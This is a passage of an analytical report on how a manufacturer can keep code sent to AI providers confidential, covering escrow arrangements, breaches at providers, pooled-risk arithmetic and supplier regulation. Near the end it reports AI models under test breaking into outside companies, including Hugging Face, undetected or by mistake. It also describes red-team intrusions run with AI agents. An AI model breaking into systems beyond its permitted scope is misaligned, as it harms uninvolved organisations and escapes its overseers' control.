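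Jordaan's post on Codekeeper's site, *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI*, presented the shutdown as an argument for escrow, but the argument is weak. The same order would probably have blocked a release of the weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export the models or transfer them to any foreign person, so a customer abroad, or an American one with foreign engineers, could hardly have received them. Amazon already held running copies, since it serves Claude from its own accounts, but it cut off access at Anthropic's request.

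Jordaan also argues that a gateway, software that switches between models, cannot help once a model is gone. But Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models kept running, so a firm with a gateway could have moved its coding agent to Claude Opus 4.8 the same evening. Fable returned with a stricter safety classifier, which flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often and passes them to Opus 4.8.

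The withdrawal did not change who held customers' data. If Brackwell had sent its code to Fable 5 on 10 June, Anthropic would have kept a copy until about 10 July under its 30-day rule, even though the model was switched off for most of that time.

To protect confidentiality, an agent has to keep something away from the provider.

| What the agent holds | Offered for frontier models? | What the agent could read | Who enforces the conditions |
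|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption keys | Partly, for stored copies | Nothing, unless it also obtains the encrypted data | The agent's key server, by refusing requests |
| Logs of prompts and outputs | No neutral agent; a cloud company holds logs for some models | Every logged conversation, unless someone else holds the key | The agent, under contract |
| The model itself | Yes, from cloud companies that also sell the service; no neutral host | Prompts, outputs and weights, unless a TEE hides them | The agent, under contract; in France, a government agency also checks |

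### Keys

A customer that controls its own encryption keys can already cut a provider off from stored copies. Some customers would rather have another company hold the keys, particularly one that foreign courts cannot easily reach.

Microsoft tried this on a large scale in Germany. In November 2015, Deutsche Telekom (2015) announced that its subsidiary T-Systems would control access to customer data in two German data centres offering Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft described T-Systems as a trustee holding the physical and logical keys. Customers worried about American warrants could hope that Microsoft would have nothing to hand over, but Directions on Microsoft (2015) cautioned that no US or European court had tested the model. Apparently none had by 2018, when Microsoft decided to drop it. According to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model*, Microsoft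 said the cloud's isolation limited the flexibility and consistency customers wanted. Microsoft manages the replacement data centres itself.

Google sells a narrower version, in which a partner holds the keys and Google keeps the encrypted data. Sambi gives the example of a German university hospital whose patient-data keys T-Systems would hold in its own data centres. Each time Google's software needs a key, it must send the outside key service a request that includes a reason. Google Cloud's *Scope of Data Boundary by Partners Solutions* lists about 40 compatible services, not including Gemini. However, Thales, a French company, advertises that its own external key service works with Google's Gemini platform. Brackwell might therefore be able to place a third party's key over some of what Gemini stores, but it should ask which copies the key covers.

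The key holder cannot read anything by itself, and it can enforce its conditions by refusing requests. It might block a strange request for last month's files, but it has to approve ordinary use. Like a customer holding its own key, it cannot see what happens to a file once it has approved the request.

### Logs

A neutral third party could hold the log and settle disputes over false alarms. It could open only the sessions behind a severe alert and tell both sides whether it found misuse. Without this arrangement, Brackwell might have to show the provider its code to keep its account.

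No frontier developer appears to offer this. The nearest equivalent is on Amazon's Bedrock service, where some developers make human review a condition of using their models. AWS reviews the content itself and does not share it with the developer. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier flags, for up to 30 days.

AWS is not a neutral agent, however, since it sells the service and needs the developers' models. At Fable 5's launch, AWS agreed to pass customers' prompts to Anthropic, and Securosis concluded, "The broker is now a passthrough." AWS has since reversed this, but the episode suggests that a custodian may give way to a party it depends on.

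Courts have long handled a similar problem. In a lawsuit over software, one company often has to show its source code to people working for a competitor, and the judge sets the rules in a protective order. The federal court in Northern California publishes a model order. Under it, the owner puts the code on a computer with no internet connection in a secured room, often at its lawyers' office. Only outside lawyers and approved experts may inspect the code, and the owner can object to an expert in advance. Reviewers may not copy files, though they can ask for limited printouts, and the owner may watch to make sure they follow the rule against copying. The experts sign an agreement to submit to the court's authority.

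Courts can penalise a breach, but the penalty does not make the information secret again. During Apple's patent suit against Samsung, Samsung's law firm sent Samsung a report without blacking out all the terms of Apple's licence with Nokia. In 2014 the court ordered the firm to pay about $2 million towards Apple's and Nokia's legal costs, but Samsung employees had already been able to read the terms.

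Who runs the machine also matters. *The New York Times*' lawyers searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024 they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of this work, apparently by accident.

Merging companies use clean teams for much the same purpose. Antitrust law restricts competitors from sharing current prices and customer terms before a merger closes. Outside lawyers and consultants, sometimes with employees who have no role in sales, therefore receive both companies' figures and report only combined results, such as expected savings. If the deal collapses, neither company has learned the other's prices. Contracts bind the team's members, and antitrust authorities can act against companies that share too much.

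A clean team or a code review works because a few named people examine limited material to answer one question. An investigation of flagged AI sessions would be similar. If the provider mistook Brackwell's security tests for an attack, a reviewer could read those sessions on a disconnected machine and report that the work was legitimate, without the provider ever seeing the code.

Enforcement would be weaker than in a lawsuit because no judge would supervise the agent. Brackwell would have to rely on its contract, and Escode's guide lists a limit on the agent's liability among the standard terms. A court could also order the agent to release the log for a purpose neither side had agreed to.

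### The model

A third party could also hold both secrets. The developer would deliver its weights, the customer would send its prompts, and the third party would run the model and return only the answers.

Researchers have designed versions of this arrangement for other purposes. *TRUCE* (2024) describes a trusted third party that runs a private model on private test questions, and both owners depend on it not to leak the model or the questions. *Data Station* (2023) is a prototype "data escrow" that runs only computations the data's owners have permitted and lets auditors check what it ran. *Enabling Personal Dataflow Sovereignty via Bolt-on Data Escrow* (2024) argues that sending every use of the data through one intermediary makes each use visible and controllable.

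Anthropic took part in a small trial with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the organization OpenMined ran a model on the institute's biology questions inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). This was meant to hide the questions from Anthropic and the weights from the institute, without either side having to rely on a person's promise not to look. The run took under two hours. However, neither the weights nor the questions were actually secret, because the trial used public questions and GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with public weights. The trial showed that the procedure works, but not that it would protect a frontier model.

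Amazon's Bedrock is the closest commercial example of third-party custody. AWS runs each model in accounts that the developer cannot access, so the developer trusts AWS with its weights and the customer trusts AWS with its prompts.

S3NS, a European host, has more outside supervision. It is a joint venture in which Thales has the majority and Google is thought to hold about 20 percent. It runs Google's cloud software on separate machines that Google's staff cannot access. Patience (2026) reports in *S3NS & Sovereignty* that the company's managers said they would reject American demands for data. In December 2025 France's cybersecurity agency approved the service against 276 requirements, which include protection from foreign laws. S3NS planned to add Google's AI platform in the second half of 2026 with only open models, though it expects to offer Gemini eventually.

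The delay before customers get a model matters as much as the promise. S3NS used to take about six months to release a service after Google delivered it, and now expects to take about one. Open-weight models are about three months behind, so a Gemini model that reached S3NS a month late could still be ahead of anything Brackwell could download. A model that arrived six months late probably would not be.

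OpenAI has announced a similar plan for Germany's public sector. It is due to launch in 2026 on Delos Cloud, a service from the software company SAP that runs on Microsoft's technology. Brackwell would not qualify because it is a private manufacturer.

### One more party to trust

The main objection to these arrangements is that an escrow agent able to read the data is one more company that could leak it and one more target for thieves. The same objection came up in the 1990s, when the US government promoted the Clipper chip, an encryption chip for which two government agencies would each hold half of every key. The chip failed, and in 1997 eleven cryptographers and security researchers warned that any large store of keys would attract attackers. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which discusses escrow of the identities of people who use AI agents, adds that state-controlled escrow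 is a poor choice for someone who mainly fears the state. It advises "do not deploy escrow here" if courts cannot be shown to restrain the escrow agent.

The strength of the objection depends on what the agent holds. Suppose any company holding Brackwell's log has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year. If the provider and the agent each hold a readable copy, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98², or almost 4 percent. If the agent holds the only copy, the chance is 2 percent. If the agent holds an encrypted log and another company holds the key, a thief has to break into both, and the chance falls to 0.02², or 0.04 percent. That last figure would be higher if both companies used the same cloud provider or one court could order both to cooperate.

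Brackwell could therefore accept a log escrow that separates the log from its key, but should be wary of one that lets the provider keep its own copy. A company that runs the model cannot separate the secrets in this way, and only a TEE can hide the secrets from that company.

It may also be hard to find an agent that both sides accept. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, make this point about audits of AI models, and add that the cost often makes a third party impractical. They propose that the developer check its own model and publish a mathematical proof that it did so correctly, without revealing the weights or the training data. Such a proof could replace some auditors, but not a host for Brackwell's prompts, since whoever runs the model still has to process them. A host would also need security good enough to protect a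 frontier developer's weights. Few companies outside the large cloud providers have that, which is probably why those providers hold both secrets today.

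## AI providers as targets for theft and espionage

The large providers hold secrets for thousands of companies. Someone who wants Brackwell's pump code could break into Brackwell, but a thief who got into its AI provider might find that code along with other customers' code.

### What a provider accumulates

Even a provider that keeps every promise in its contracts holds a lot on any given day.

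| What it holds | How long | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Usually up to 30 days; at Anthropic, up to two years if flagged | Read code, designs and memos, along with the model's explanations of them |
| Uploaded files and document indexes | Until the customer deletes them or they expire | Read whole documents |
| Credentials for connected systems | While the connection lasts | Log in to the customer's own systems |
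| Account data | At least while the account is open | Learn who manages the account and write them convincing fake emails |
| Software flaws the model has found | As long as other outputs, or longer in the provider's own research | Break into the customer, or into anyone who uses its products |

Brackwell's 100 engineers would produce about 600 gigabytes of prompt logs in 30 days, so a provider with 10,000 customers of that size would hold 6 million gigabytes. Copying all of it over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about eight weeks, which should give the provider time to notice. But most of the log is repetition, because agents resend the same transcript on every turn. If each passage appeared 20 times, a thief who could remove the duplicates before copying would need less than three days for the whole log and about half a minute for Brackwell's share. A spy who wants one company's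 code is therefore much harder to catch than one who wants the whole log.

Customers can shrink this store by keeping the logs themselves, as Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* allows, but the provider still holds their credentials. When an engineer connects an AI assistant to the firm's code host or file store, the provider usually receives a token, a long random password that lets software log in on the engineer's behalf. A deletion schedule does little to protect against a stolen token, because a thief can use it to open the customer's current files as well as whatever the engineer once pasted into a prompt.

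In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens from Salesloft, whose Drift product puts an AI chatbot on companies' websites. They used the tokens to copy records from customers' accounts at Salesforce, which stores sales data, and searched the records for passwords. Google's security researchers estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected. Salesloft is not a frontier developer, but the large providers' assistants connect to customers' systems in much the same way.

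### Software flaws that nobody has fixed

Security firms have long held lists of their clients' unfixed flaws. AI providers now hold them too, because companies ask models to look for weaknesses in their code, and a thief could use the answers to break into those companies' systems.

The largest public example is Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to let selected organizations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws, before attackers had anything similar. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the project later added about 150 organizations in over 15 countries.

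Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six security firms had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that about nine in ten were real, though only 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

Fixing the flaws is much slower. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain the software, who had fixed 75. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them, so it knew of about 1,280 serious flaws that were still open. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's count across all severities, which was 1,596 reported flaws in 281 projects, 97 of them fixed. VulnCheck, which tracks software flaws, found that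 five months into the project only 9.8 percent of the findings had reached a maintainer and maintainers had fixed 0.8 percent, or 202.

Anthropic follows the industry's usual disclosure rule. It publishes a flaw 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a fix becomes available, whichever comes first, so that users have time to update. It says the number of fixes is also low because it may be missing some that maintainers made quietly, and because maintainers are overloaded. Some maintainers have asked it to slow down.

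Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found the figures odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details. Outsiders have to wait for the details because publishing them before the flaws are fixed would help attackers. Schneier also disputes that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The unpublished list is worth more to a thief if Mythos is better, because the thief couldn't find the same flaws as easily with another model, though Anthropic expected other companies to have models of similar skill soon.

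Customers can usually repair their own code faster than volunteers can repair open-source code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that lets businesses scan their own code, users fixed over 2,100 flaws. Brackwell is in a worse position because its control software runs inside pumps owned by other companies. If its agent found a way to take over a controller, Brackwell might write the fix in a day, but a water company might not install it until the next planned shutdown. The agent's report would stay in the provider's log for 30 days, and the flaw could stay open much longer.

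### Break-ins at providers and their suppliers

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *New York Times* report that revealed the theft, says the hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its AI. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* reports that the systems that store user data were not affected either. According to 21CTO's *Did a Hacker Breach OpenAI's Internal AI Discussions?*, OpenAI maintained that the hacker had acted alone and had taken no customer or partner data. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, and customers learned of the theft 15 months later from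 the *Times* report.

In November 2025, an intruder copied a file of data about OpenAI's API customers from Mixpanel, a company that measured how people used OpenAI's website for developers. Mixpanel had detected a campaign of fraudulent text messages. The file contained names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details, and user and organization IDs. OpenAI said the intruder had not obtained prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details. It stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers to expect fake messages. If Brackwell's data had been in the file, a thief would have known whom to email there and which service to impersonate.

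The intrusion into Anthropic in October 2026 also went through suppliers. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) describes how Cathedral, a security start-up, sent AI agents against Anthropic under a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws. Anthropic said the researchers first spent several days failing to break into its own software. They then turned to business software from other companies and got in within 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

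Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had accessed a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including data on business contacts at some customers and basic user account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its weights. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Washington Post*'s investigation, adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off access the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws. It switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had repaired it.

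The two companies disagree about how much this matters. In its draft report, Cathedral presented it as a warning that weak office software can expose the most advanced organizations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had broken the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral answered that it had kept its access to a minimum. Both have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic depends on its customers' trust. One of Cathedral's founders was also the Pentagon's chief data officer and reportedly took part in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

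Alex Stamos, who heads information security at the AI company Cognition, read the draft at the *Post*'s request. He thought the researchers had found a significant problem that is common wherever outside applications connect to a company's systems, and that Anthropic could have managed it better. Neither side claims that the researchers read customers' prompts.

A test of OpenAI that became public in September 2026 came closer to customers' data. Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, explains that three researchers at the security company Hacktron combined a flaw in the software behind OpenAI's community forum with another in its login system. This gave them access to the ChatGPT and Codex accounts of people who had signed in to the forum, including an OpenAI employee whose Codex account was connected to the company's internal code. The researchers avoided looking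 at sensitive information and proved their access by proposing a harmless change to that code. OpenAI repaired its flaw about 14 hours after their first report and paid them $6,500.

A criminal with the same access could have read forum users' saved conversations, and could have reached a company's code through a Codex account connected to its repository. An engineer at Brackwell who had once asked a question on the forum might have been exposed, whatever Brackwell's contract said about retention. The researchers could not build a reliable attack with Claude Opus 4.8, but they built one overnight when Anthropic released Opus 5.

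Other incidents in 2026 exposed the providers' own secrets. In April, unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, which the public had first learned of because Anthropic left details of it in an open database (Fortune, 2026). In May, hackers compromised two OpenAI employees' devices and exposed the company's credentials for npm, a public store of software packages, according to a summary by GlobalBR News (2026). A thief with credentials like those might be able to publish a tampered version of a provider's software, which customers would then install.

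Providers' own mistakes have also exposed customers' conversations. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys in plaintext. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz told it, but nobody outside the company knows whether someone else had found it first.

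### Insiders

On 9 October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. TechSpot (October 2026) reported that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. According to Yildirim, the engineer had allegedly been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, and the FBI was exploring whether the engineer meant to pass information to the Saudi government. The accusation concerns the company's conversations, not its customers' data.

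States have used insiders to get at users' data before. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as a foreign government's agent, after prosecutors showed that he had looked up the accounts of its critics. Companies, including Anthropic, usually defend against this by letting very few people read the data and recording each time they do. These controls would not stop a reviewer who was willing to be caught, or an engineer who could change the software that handles prompts.

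### Customers' stolen logins

Many thieves get in with a customer's own password. In 2023 the security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins on more than 100,000 devices infected with infostealers, malicious programs that collect passwords. A hacker later claimed to be selling 20 million OpenAI logins. OpenAI investigated, and the researchers quoted in Decrypt's *OpenAI Hack?* doubted the claim. The security company KELA traced the sample it checked to infostealers, which suggests the logins came from users' computers and not from a break-in at OpenAI.

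A thief who steals the password to a chat account can read its whole saved history. A stolen API key mainly lets the thief use the model at the customer's expense, though it may also give access to files the customer has stored with the provider. In 2024 the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud logins to run AI models at their victims' expense, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. Brackwell can protect itself against most of this with a second login step, spending limits on its keys, and a rule that engineers delete old conversations.

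### Whether anyone has stolen business prompts in bulk

There is no public case of many companies' prompts being stolen from a leading AI provider. Intruders have taken customers' contact details and providers' internal discussions, and researchers have shown that more data was accessible. The closest case is DeepSeek's open database, which exposed prompts, but there is no proof that anyone stole them.

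The absence of a public case is limited evidence that no customer's secrets have been stolen, because a theft could go unreported or unnoticed. OpenAI did not disclose its 2023 break-in to the public for more than a year, and OpenAI's promise of prompt notice might not cover a stolen pump-timing routine. A spy who copied the routine would have no reason to reveal it, and Brackwell might only notice when a competitor's pumps improved.

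So far, the spies and thieves on record appear to have sought the providers' technology more than their customers'. They do not always have to break in to get it. One other method is distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, and OpenAI's *Security* page lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a distillation campaign. But an intruder who broke in to steal a model's weights could also take customers' data.

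### The argument about pooling

Critics of pooling argue that a foreign intelligence service would be unlikely to spend millions of dollars breaking into a pump manufacturer, but might spend that much to read the code of banks, chip designers and arms companies in one place. A single mistake by the provider can also affect every customer. The flaw in OpenAI's login system, for example, did not depend on how carefully a customer had set up its account.

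Customers also have few alternatives after a serious breach. If a provider had to shut down for a week to remove an intruder, its customers would all lose their coding agents at the same time, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. A firm that switched to another developer would send its code to a second company while the first might still hold a copy.

The counterargument is that AI providers defend themselves better than most of their customers could. Anthropic's own software withstood Cathedral for several days, and OpenAI fixed its login flaw in 14 hours. A small manufacturer might take weeks to install an update and have nobody watching its network at night. During tests in 2026, Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies undetected, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026). Three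 companies are a small sample, and Anthropic apparently missed the break-ins too, although it was running the tests. Specialist technology firms can also be breached. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models, also under test, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for much of the industry.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that 100 firms each face an independent 2 percent chance of a breach every year, and that a provider they all share faces a 0.5 percent chance but loses every firm's data if breached.

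| | 100 firms on their own | One shared provider |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expected to lose their secrets each year | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one firm loses them | 87% | 0.5% |
| Chance that all 100 lose them together | Practically zero | 0.5% |

Pooling cuts both each firm's risk and the expected number of victims by three quarters. But it adds a small chance of many firms being hit at once, which would be very unlikely otherwise. If each loss cost $5 million, the average yearly cost would fall from $10 million to $2.5 million, but in about one year in 200 it would be $500 million.

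The customers would bear nearly all of that cost. Under the standard cap on damages, a provider that charged each customer $60,000 a year would owe them at most $6 million in total, unless an exception applied.

The table also assumes that the firms' secrets exist only at the provider, but Brackwell would still have its repository, laptops and engineers. Its chance of losing the timing routine, either through these or through the provider, would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.995, or about 2.5 percent. Across all 100 firms, the expected number of victims would be 2.5 a year instead of 2. Better security at the provider reduces the risk from sending the code there, but not the risk to the firm's own copy.

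For a firm choosing between a hosted model and its own server, the most useful comparison is with that 2.5 percent. An extra server adds little risk if Brackwell maintains it well, because an intruder in the network could already reach the repository. If Brackwell neglects updates or leaves the server open to the internet, the firm's yearly chance of a breach could easily rise from 2 percent to 3, and the hosted model would be safer. A bank with a large security team would probably find its own server safer.

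The 0.5 percent figure is the most open to dispute because it depends on how hard attackers try. If a provider's growing store of secrets attracted enough effort to raise its yearly risk to 3 percent, pooling would produce more victims on average than 100 firms storing their secrets separately, even if no firm kept a copy on its own systems. Nobody has published an estimate that could settle this, and the public record is too short to provide one.

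A single firm has little reason to care whether 99 others lose their secrets on the same day, but governments, insurers and anyone who relies on all 100 firms have reason to. Customers can therefore each make a sensible decision and together create a risk that none of them would choose for the economy as a whole.

### Two breaches in the cloud

Breaches of shared services have usually affected only some customers. In 2023 hackers based in China obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which prove that a user has logged in. They used it to forge tokens that gave them access to the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department.

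A US government review board called the intrusion preventable and criticized Microsoft's security culture. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers got the key, which it should have retired in 2021. The State Department discovered the theft using detailed activity logs that Microsoft at the time sold only to customers on its more expensive plans.

The key could have opened many more mailboxes, but the hackers chose targets of interest to a government. A state that broke into an AI provider would probably choose among the provider's customers the same way. Brackwell's best protection might then be its obscurity, unless its pumps supplied a military base or a nuclear plant.

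In 2024 criminals stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. They logged in to the customers' accounts with passwords that infostealer malware had collected, some of them years before. The accounts did not require a second login step. The security firm Mandiant and Snowflake warned roughly 165 organizations, less than 2 percent of Snowflake's customers, that they might have lost data. One was AT&T, which lost records of the calls and texts of nearly all its mobile customers.

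Mandiant found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake itself. This shows a gap in the argument that specialists defend data better, since a provider's strong security does not protect a customer whose password has been stolen. But a provider can often close such a gap for all its customers at once. Snowflake later began to require a second login step, which it could have done earlier and which an AI provider can do now.

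Both cases suggest that the invented example is too extreme in assuming that a breach exposes every customer or none. If a breach at the shared provider exposed 20 of the 100 firms, the expected number of victims would fall from 0.5 a year to 0.1. How far a breach spreads depends largely on whether the provider separates its customers' data and gives each customer a different key, and Brackwell can ask the provider about both.

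### Rules for critical suppliers

Financial regulators worried about shared suppliers before frontier models existed, because many banks depend on the same few cloud companies. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires a bank to consider the risk of relying on too few suppliers before it signs a contract for an important function. The bank must also keep a register of its technology contracts and have a plan for leaving a supplier.

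The act also lets the EU's financial authorities directly supervise the most important suppliers, which they identify by weighing how many financial firms depend on a supplier, how much damage its failure would do and how hard it would be to replace. They can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an information request or inspection can be fined up to 1 percent of its average daily turnover each day for up to six months, a total of at most about half a percent of a year's turnover. If a supplier ignores a recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, make banks stop using the service.

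In November 2025 the authorities named the first 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Google was the only leading frontier developer the list clearly covered, and only because of its cloud business. A supervised company processes the prompts of a European bank that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, but not those of a bank that buys Claude directly from Anthropic. The authorities revise the list every year, so this may change.

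Britain has had a similar system since January 2025, but the Treasury has to choose the suppliers. A year later it had chosen none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud companies by the end of 2026. US regulators do not publish a list of critical suppliers. A 1962 law lets them examine certain services that other companies perform for banks, such as bookkeeping, but it is unclear how much of an AI model's work would count.

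Some banks have negotiated protections that regulators do not yet require. Eight members of one industry group helped Anthropic design its system of customer-held logs. Brackwell could not have obtained this system on its own, but it may benefit if Anthropic offers it to smaller customers.

None of the financial rules protects a manufacturer. The EU's AI Act applies directly to frontier developers and requires those with the most capable models to secure these models against theft. But that duty covers the model and the machines it runs on, not the code that Brackwell sends to it.
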